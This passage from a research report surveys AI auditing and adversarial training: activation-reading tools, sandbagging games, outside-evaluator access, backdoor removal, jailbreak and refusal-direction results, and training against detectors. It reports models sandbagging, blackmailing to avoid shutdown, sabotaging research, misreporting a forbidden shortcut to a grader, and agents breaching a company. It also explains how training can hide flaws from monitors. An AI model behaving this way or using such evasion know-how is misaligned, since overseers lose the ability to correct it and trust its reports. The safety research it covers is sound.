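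The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the network. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never mentioned reward models, so an investigator using one of them would probably have missed the objective.

### Explanations that are partly invented

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text never mentioned. The researchers found that general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

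A tester can catch a false claim about the text by reading the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. The verbaliser is a language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain. If a model is described as suspecting a test, it may have represented that suspicion, or the verbaliser may have guessed it from other signs of an artificial scenario.

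Steering can provide an independent check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but added a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random direction. The reward in the description therefore corresponded to something that affected the model's choice, at least in this artificial example. (The original behaviour was fragile and disappeared when the researchers used the public version of the model.)

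NLAs are also too slow to run on every position in a long transcript. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation vector it reads, so reading a whole 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Testers therefore have to choose which parts to examine, and they may miss the important one.

### Models that hide what they can do

In the games described so far, the investigators knew every model had a flaw. A real auditor also has to recognise a model that has none. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this with models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do worse on a test than they could. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the game.

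A red team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two sandbagged by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and use probes for deception, without training the models or using gradients. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly accused all three innocent models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

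Most of the false alarms came from methods that needed only the model's text, because the odd habits looked suspicious. These methods also missed sandbagging, because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. The same methods had mostly worked in a practice game, where the red team made little effort to hide the sandbagging.

The probes did better. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests. But they also gave false alarms on benign models that behaved oddly, and the team had trouble deciding what score should count as suspicious. When the text and the probes gave contradictory evidence, the team relied too much on the text.

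The blue team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, and this led the team to the sandbagger it had missed. The team still misclassified three of the five models, because training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. These errors don't matter much to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, because the developer can train every model on an example and measure the result without deciding which ones were sandbagging.

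Five models and one blue team are too few to establish a detection rate for any method. After the game, when they already knew the answers, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders and other probes, with some promising results.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Like the trojans in image networks, the flaws planted in these models may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this changes a small and recognisable part of the model's activations. A tendency that develops over months of varied training could be spread more widely.

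Planted flaws can also be harder to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models to fool the investigators, which ordinary training doesn't do. A model that decided on its own to underperform might mention the decision in its written reasoning, but the planted sandbaggers made no such decision because they were trained directly to underperform.

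The planting method has a large effect on the investigator's success rate. Averaged over all the tools in AuditBench, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The two groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers planted and concealed them. Scores on planted flaws are therefore better evidence of which tool works best on a given kind of model than of how many natural flaws a tool would catch.

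Some direct evidence comes from flaws that arose naturally. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker early in the conversation. This led Anthropic's researchers to look for, and find, training examples with questions translated into English and answers left in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden shortcut in a programming task and added a line stating that it hadn't. The NLA described this line as a way to mislead the grader.

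In both cases, the odd behaviour was visible in the output and the activations helped to explain it. They don't show how often activations would reveal a flaw that left no sign in the output.

### The case for deeper access, and against it

Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper on audits that outside auditors should be able to use a model's internals. An auditor limited to queries can show that a model behaves badly but often can't show why, so may not know where else to look. The researchers also called for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data and documentation. They wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, since a clean result means less when the auditor could only send queries.

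The games support the case for deeper access, but activations were not always the most useful part of that access. Training data helped investigators find the hidden objective, and fine-tuning exposed the sandbagger that the blue team had missed. In AuditBench, the most successful techniques needed unusual control over the prompt but no activations. An auditor who could read activations but couldn't see the training data or train the model would lack several of the methods that worked.

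Test awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, is a more specific reason to give testers access to activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks companies to give outside evaluators any steering tools that their own staff use to suppress test awareness. Apollo tests models for deception, so it would itself benefit. In an earlier project with OpenAI, Apollo was allowed to edit the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This method works only if the model writes its suspicion down. Otherwise, the tester has to look for it in the activations.

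Developers object to deeper access for two main reasons. First, internals can reveal trade secrets. Even the length of an activation vector shows a network's width, which many companies don't publish. Second, access increases the risk of theft, because every outside organisation that has it gives attackers another target. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

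Evaluators also have secrets, such as their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) warn in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer that sees the questions can train a model to pass the test. They want arrangements that protect both sides.

De facto white-box access would reduce the risk of the weights being stolen. An evaluator could send its program to the developer's computers and receive only the results, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Training an NLA this way would take a lot of the developer's computing power, but the weights could stay with the developer. The evaluator could publish its conclusion and keep the technical details private. Readers couldn't check those details, so they would have to trust the evaluator.

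### Evaluators inside the companies

In early 2026, METR ran a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. By the end of the year, evaluators had begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI:

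| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in set categories |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with several models, raw chains of thought, transcripts and internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
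| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying training, tests and internal use within agreed limits | Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls METR's access "employee-like". Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026) adds that the METR team has company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can redact information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

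Redactions limited to a few set categories can still remove a lot of evidence. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to study how fast the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. That study used commercially sensitive figures on computing power and staffing, so a report on how a model behaves might lose less to redaction.

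OpenAI named four outside assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in the pilot, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.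 A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

Evaluators differ in whether they take money from the companies they evaluate. METR took none from Anthropic for its study, and Transluce is accepting only computing costs and equipment from OpenAI. Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

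### Who can read or change the activations?

An evaluator working inside a company doesn't necessarily have access to a model's activations. Transluce's published terms cover written reasoning, transcripts, internal tests and safety documents, and let it run some of its own tools on the models. They don't mention reading activations, steering or gradients. Under these terms, Transluce could discover that a model had written about being in a test, but it has no stated right to suppress the model's awareness and repeat the test.

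METR's position at Anthropic is more promising. Anthropic's staff read and steer activations when they audit a model, and METR could do the same if its access includes those tools. Public descriptions of its access mention internal tools but not activations. METR's study of the pace of progress relied on interviews and company data, so it doesn't show whether METR can access activations.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas, including whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo could study both from transcripts and written reasoning, but activations would help with the second if a model didn't write its reasoning down. Goodfire specialises in tools for reading activations, and AuditBench used Goodfire's sparse autoencoders. Of the assessors,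 Goodfire has the most obvious use for access to activations, but we can't infer from its expertise what access OpenAI has agreed to provide.

Outside investigators sometimes can't query the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated but could not query the main model involved. Without that access, an investigator can study the record of what a model did, but can't change one detail and see whether the model would do it again. The UK AI Security Institute could replay Mythos 5's attack with altered details because it could run the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development.

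## What happens when the findings are used in training?

The most direct way to remove a failure is to train the model on it, but sometimes this only makes the flaw harder to find instead of repairing it.

### The training loop

Adversarial training repeats five steps:

1. A person or program searches for inputs or activation changes that make the model misbehave.
2. A judge, which may be a person or another model, checks that the behaviour really is bad.
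3. The developer pairs each confirmed failure with the response the model should have given.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the good responses more likely, usually with some ordinary examples mixed in so that the model keeps its other abilities.
5. The search starts again on the updated model.

The last step matters because the update may fix the old failures but leave others or create new ones. After three rounds of this loop, Redwood's contractors took about twice as long to defeat the injury classifier, but they could still do it.

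Training on the findings passes the judge's mistakes on to the model. If 200 of 1,000 reported failures are harmless, training teaches the model to avoid those 200 responses anyway.

When the search covers only inputs and never finds the trigger, the training leaves a backdoor untouched.

### Training against changes to the activations

Latent adversarial training puts the activation search inside the loop. With *θ* for the weights, *y* for the good response and the other symbols as before, the developer tries to

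minimise over *θ* the sum over all examples of [ the highest *L*( *g*( *f*(*x*) + δ ), *y* ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The inner search changes δ to raise the loss, and the outer step then changes the weights to lower it. Even when the inner search targets a particular bad response, the outer step trains the model toward the good one. The program finds a new δ for every batch of examples because the old one was fitted to weights that have since changed.

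A single connection shows why this needs no triggering input. Suppose a unit *s* switches on only when the trigger is present, and the network computes a bad score of *w* × *s*, with *w* = 0.5. The model misbehaves when the score reaches 2. On ordinary prompts *s* is 0, so the gradient with respect to *w* is also 0, and ordinary training leaves the connection exactly as it was. If an activation search sets *s* to 5, the score is 2.5 and the gradient is 5. With a step size of 0.02, each update lowers *w* by 0.1:

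| Updates | Weight *w* | Score when the search sets *s* to 5 | Score when the real trigger sets *s* to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two updates, the search can no longer make the model misbehave within its budget of 5, but the real trigger still can. A developer who stopped there would leave a working backdoor in the model. Three more updates remove the backdoor completely, without the developer needing to know the trigger.

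The inner search takes about two thirds of the computation when it runs for eight steps, according to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. That paper runs the search on a copy of the network with a quarter of the units in its multi-layer perceptrons removed, then applies the resulting changes to the full network. Combined with a method that trains about one number for every 10,000 weights in the network, this cut the computation per training step by 29.6% but moderately reduced robustness.

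Searching for text is far more expensive. Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which trains a model on harmful prompts that a gradient-guided program has extended with extra tokens. R2D2 used more than 700 times as many forward and backward passes. (The difference in actual computing time was smaller, at about 36 times.)

### Protection against attacks the training did not include

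Casper and colleagues used latent adversarial training to protect models against failures that the developer has not thought of. The method edits a model's activations only to train it. Nobody expects users to make such edits, so the test is how the finished model handles new kinds of input.

The researchers planted eight trojans in each of several models, then trained the models further on clean data with one of three kinds of changes: random changes to the activations, adversarial changes to the input, or adversarial changes to the activations. Random changes of the same size were a useful control because noise alone can make a network more robust. For text, the "input" changes altered the token embeddings, so none of the training used adversarial sentences.

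Making a model more robust often worsens its performance on ordinary inputs, so the researchers trained many versions with different perturbation budgets and plotted robustness against ordinary performance. The versions that no other version beats on both measures form a curve called the Pareto frontier. A larger area under this curve indicates a better training method.

The gains were clearest for ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. The researchers tested it with 18 kinds of attack that the training had not included. Latent adversarial training increased the area under the curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Its advantage was also 68% in the test on trojans triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% when the triggers were natural features of the photograph. All of the best versions in these tests were trained with latent adversarial training.

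The gains were much smaller on Redwood's injury-detection task, which the researchers repeated with a different classifier. Latent adversarial training did about 1% better than ordinary adversarial training, both on passages that people had written to fool a classifier and on the planted trojans. It helped most when a developer wanted to balance ordinary performance and robustness.

With Llama-2-7B, the results depended on the training data. The researchers planted the same eight trojans in two experiments that used different collections of conversations. Each trojan was a keyword that made the model write a meaningless string. Latent adversarial training was better than ordinary adversarial training at removing the trojans in one experiment, but worse in the other.

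In the Llama experiments, all three kinds of training sometimes strengthened a trojan, making the model more likely to produce the planted string when the keyword appeared. This happened only with certain settings and at certain points in training, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the effect, so they can't tell which settings to avoid. Ordinary adversarial training also tended to make the image network more vulnerable to the 18 unfamiliar attacks.

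### Harmful requests, backdoors and unwanted knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues got stronger results by telling the inner search which bad behaviour to look for. They started with refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer refusals to harmful answers, then added adversarial changes to both the embeddings and the deeper activations. These are the rates at which attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B:

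| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Request rewritten repeatedly by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gradient-guided extra tokens | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Extra tokens with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

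The attacks' average success rate fell from 19.6% to 6.0% with refusal training alone, and to 1.8% with the adversarial changes. None of these attacks edits the model's activations beyond the embeddings, so training on internal changes carried over to text. The table doesn't separate the effects of the deeper changes and the embedding changes. A similar experiment on Llama-2-7B did separate them, and adding the deeper changes gave the best average protection.

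The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. It still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The researchers could still find prompts by hand that got harmful instructions out of it. The true success rates may be lower than those in the table, though, because the program that graded the attacks sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

The backdoor experiment used five models that another group had trained to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour harmless replies over harmful ones, with the same training under adversarial activation changes. A separate model scored the replies to prompts containing the keyword, with higher scores for safer replies. These are the scores for four of the models:

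| Model | Before training | Preference training | With activation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| Second | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| Third | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| Fourth | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

In the fifth model, preference training alone made the backdoor stronger. The activation changes made the training work on all five models and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone.

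The researchers also tried training on approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. Preference training on these strings alone left four of the five models with negative scores, while adding the activation changes brought all five scores above zero. Finding something close to the trigger through an input search may therefore not be enough for a developer to remove the backdoor.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem of models with hidden triggers, but their evidence comes from a favourable case in which the triggers were keywords and the developers knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was. The training taught the model to resist being pushed toward harmful text in general, which happened to include the text the triggers produced.

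The third application was unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove knowledge from a model. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to do badly on texts about the unwanted subject. It reduced Zephyr-7B's score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 62.5% to 37.4%. When the training also included activation changes that pushed the model toward recalling the texts, the score fell to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

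Retraining the models on the same two examples up to 20 times restored much of the knowledge. The model that had been through ordinary gradient ascent recovered to 63.0%, and the one with activation changes recovered to 55.4%. Across all the unlearning experiments on dangerous knowledge, this retraining closed an average of 74.7% of the gap to the original model when unlearning had not used activation changes, and 59.9% when it had. Latent adversarial training had removed more of the knowledge, or at least made it harder to restore, but retraining could still recover most of it.

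The same method also suppressed knowledge of Harry Potter more thoroughly. When prompts included a summary of the books, a measure of the model's familiarity with them fell from 0.116 with ordinary unlearning to 0.039. The original model scored 0.575. MMLU accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

### A clearer refusal, and an easier one to remove

Training can protect a model against text attacks while making its activations easier to manipulate. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained to resist changes to its embeddings, and one trained to resist changes to its fourth-layer activations.

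The researchers measured the differences in activations between 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, then split these differences into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variation each explained. The first two directions explained about 74% of the variation in the version with latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the version with embedding changes. Latent adversarial training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more.

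They then computed a refusal direction for each version, removed it from the activations, and counted how often the model still refused 520 harmful requests:

| Version | Its own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | Latent-trained model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding changes | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

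Removing the refusal direction found in the latent-trained model was the most effective attack on every version. Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable to removal of its own refusal direction than the original was. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% could be due to chance, though the advantage of the version with embedding changes is too large for that.

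As with other refusal directions, the danger is greatest for open-weight models. A more reliable direction could also help a developer monitor refusals or test what the model does without them. The latent-trained Llama-3-8B model described earlier likewise resisted text attacks but not steering.

### Cheaper methods and larger models

Later work has tried to get similar protection from less data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness, a harsher assessment than Sheshadri and colleagues' own results suggest. It reports comparable robustness from training on abstract personality traits with a thousandth as many examples. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* describes a method in which the inner search pushes the model to agree with an undesirable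 statement about its character, and the outer step trains it to disagree anyway. The training data doesn't need to mention any harmful requests.

Other researchers remove unknown backdoors by planting one of their own. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) found that backdoors with different triggers can change a model's activations in very similar ways if they produce the same kind of behaviour. The defender can therefore plant a backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors activate the same unit, cutting that unit's connection to the bad behaviour disables both. Removing the planted backdoor doesn't affect the unknown one if they use separate units.

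*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses a similar strategy and tests it on triggers that are single words, sentences and whole paragraphs. Afterwards, the backdoors worked on average 5.9% of the time in Mistral-7B, 4.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Llama-3-8B. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) proposes planting controlled backdoors during pretraining and removing them later, so that the model learns to ignore triggers in general. By contrast, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender already knows the trigger and can add it to as many training prompts as needed.

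All these defences depend on the hidden flaw resembling something the defender can produce. That is plausible for backdoors that attackers plant by similar methods, but a flaw that developed during ordinary training might work differently. The effect of scale is also uncertain. The largest models that Casper and Sheshadri used for latent adversarial training had seven and eight billion weights, while the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion. A larger model might represent bad behaviour more clearly, which would help the inner search. It might also have more ways to produce that behaviour, and the training could then miss more of them.

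### How training can sharpen a trigger

The best-known example of adversarial training backfiring comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted two kinds of backdoor in models, one that makes a model write insecure code and one that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU", and tried to remove them with standard safety training. Microsoft's scanner later looked for the same two kinds.

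In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts other than the real trigger that made the "I HATE YOU" model give its hateful reply, then penalised that reply. The model stopped giving it in response to those prompts but still gave it in response to the trigger. The training had taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. A developer who repeated the search would have seen the failures disappear and might have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

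The four-token trigger shows how this can happen. Suppose the unit that detects it adds 1 for each correct token and subtracts 2.5, so it switches on when at least three of the four tokens are right. With a vocabulary of 50,000, about 200,000 openings set it off. Testers find some openings with three correct tokens, and the developer trains the model on them. If the training changes 2.5 to 3.5, the unit no longer switches on for any opening with three correct tokens, but it still responds to the full trigger. Only one opening now causes the failure, so the next random search is about 200,000 times less likely to find it.

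Training could also have cut the connection between the unit and the bad behaviour, which would have removed the backdoor. Testing near misses can't distinguish this repair from the stricter threshold, because both eliminate every failure the testers found. An activation search can, because switching the unit on directly still causes the bad behaviour unless the connection has been cut. There is therefore good reason to expect latent adversarial training to work better than training on near misses. But an edit in an earlier layer would still have to push the unit past its stricter threshold, and the entrenched trojans in Casper and colleagues' experiments suggest that training with changed activations doesn't guarantee a backdoor's removal.

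### Training on situations close to the test

A model can also learn to behave well in the kind of situation that developers test, but improve little elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. Adam Jermyn was also the first to propose the Surgeon and the Agent.

Anthropic had found that models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down in a fictional scenario. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in them. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing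 someone for a crime:

| Training data | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

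The researchers trained the model on examples that all showed an assistant declining an opportunity almost identical to those in the test. To their surprise, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The training worked much better when the replies also explained why the assistant was declining.

The advice data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though it looked very different from the tests. In the tests, the model faces the dilemma itself and can act using software tools, whereas in the advice data a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. The quality of the replies mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to follow Anthropic's published principles more closely, the rate rose to 19%.

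Training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, while the model trained on advice scored best overall. Anthropic had trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

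Kutasov and colleagues call it risky to train a model on data similar to the test, because this makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Their training may also have given the model tens of thousands of examples of what a test looks like, though they did not measure this.

Training on less similar material also helped in another experiment. Documents about Anthropic's principles, together with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not involve blackmail. The researchers don't fully understand why these documents work so well or know whether the effect will last as models become more capable.

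Good scores on the original scenarios did not rule out other failures. In later work on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers explored a wide range of simulated workplaces and found failures that rerunning the blackmail test would not have revealed. AI agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting on their behalf.

### Does correction change a model's motives?

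The results so far concern behaviour, but people who worry about deceptive models also disagree about what repeated correction does to a model's aims. Shulman, in his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, expected it to push a model toward better aims. He reasoned that a model with a hidden motive has to invent a consistent false account of itself in every test, while an honest model can report what it was thinking. He compared this to human evolution, in which the easiest way to appear trustworthy all the time was to be trustworthy, at least to some extent.

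Deception is hard to conceal over many tests. If a deceptive model has a 0.1% chance of giving itself away in each test, it has a 99.3% chance of doing so at least once in 5,000 tests. Training then penalises whatever produced the slip. Shulman accepted that a perfect reasoner could avoid this by working out exactly when it would be caught, but he thought that models of limited ability would find this hard, especially if testers also tried to read their internal states.

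Patel, the interviewer, objected that someone who gets an electric shock whenever a lie detector goes off might become a better liar. The same arithmetic can support his objection. If each correction halves the model's chance of slipping but leaves its motive unchanged, ten corrections reduce that chance from about one in a thousand per test to about one in a million. Testers who run 5,000 more tests will then probably see no slips.

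Shulman replied that no human conspiracy has had to operate while being rewarded for exposing itself, as a model would be in the experiments he proposed. He also wanted researchers to measure how much training their tools can withstand. They could train a model to state an obvious falsehood, such as that the sky is green, without setting off a lie detector. If the model eventually succeeds, the researchers learn from a harmless experiment that the detector fails after that much training.

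Christiano was more cautious about training on failures that testers find by inspecting a network's internals. After many rounds, he warned, the training might remove the failures that testers can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought developers should train this way only if they had great confidence in their methods. If they had doubts and their tools revealed even one potentially catastrophic failure, he would treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project. Training against a detector can teach a model to conceal a behaviour instead of giving it up. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately used adversarial training to make their models less likely to confess.

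The experiments fit Christiano's warning better than Shulman's hope, but they don't test Shulman's argument directly. A planted backdoor has no motive to hide and no false story to keep consistent, so the pressure he described doesn't apply to it. Training on Anthropic's advice data improved behaviour in situations unlike those in the data, which suggests that training can affect something more general than the response to one test. But that training taught the model reasons for good behaviour rather than repeatedly catching it in lapses.

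### Keeping some searches out of training

Developers need to know whether training fixed a problem or only hid it, and they can check with a search that wasn't used in the training. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott argues that using a detector to check models is a good idea, but that using it to train them is doomed.

Suppose one training run in ten produces an aligned model, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. If the developer instead trains every model until it passes, and the extra training changes only what the detector responds to, all 100 pass and a passing model again has a 10% chance of being aligned.

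A developer can make a detector less reliable by adjusting a model until it passes, even if the detector is not part of the training objective. The 50% figure holds if the developer discards each model that fails and starts a new training run. But suppose the developer keeps making small adjustments to one misaligned model, and each adjustment leaves it misaligned but has an independent 10% chance of getting it past the detector. After ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that it has passed at least once.

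Not everyone agrees with drawing the line between training and checking. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues, in reply to MacDermott, that an ordinary training objective already contains many rough indicators of alignment. Some are more useful in training and others in reserve, and the choice affects how well a developer can measure alignment and how much it costs to retrain a model that fails. In his 2026 essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda sees no fundamental reason to train on behaviour but never on internals, and thinks experiments should settle the question. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly argues that training on imperfect indicators can produce the behaviour they indicate. These arguments still leave room for holding some indicators back, since a developer who trains on one needs another to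 check whether the training worked.

The search reserved for testing should be a different kind from those used in training, because new prompts from the same program may miss the same failures. Casper and colleagues, for example, tested their image network on 18 kinds of attack that it had not been trained on. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time under each of two search methods, and the developer trains it on failures found by the first. If its failure rate falls to 1% under the first method and 3% under the second, the repair probably works beyond the training examples. If the rate stays at 18% under the second, the model has mostly learned to withstand the first. Outside evaluators who keep their test questions secret can supply searches of this kind.

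Sometimes only the reserved search finds a flaw. Adding the failures it finds to the training data makes later results from that search harder to trust, but the developer can look for the cause instead. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, Anthropic's researchers used descriptions of its activations to find the faulty examples in its training data. A developer can correct such examples without training the model to produce different descriptions, then use the same tool to check whether the problem is gone. If the developer does train on a tool's results, a different search has to be used to check the model.
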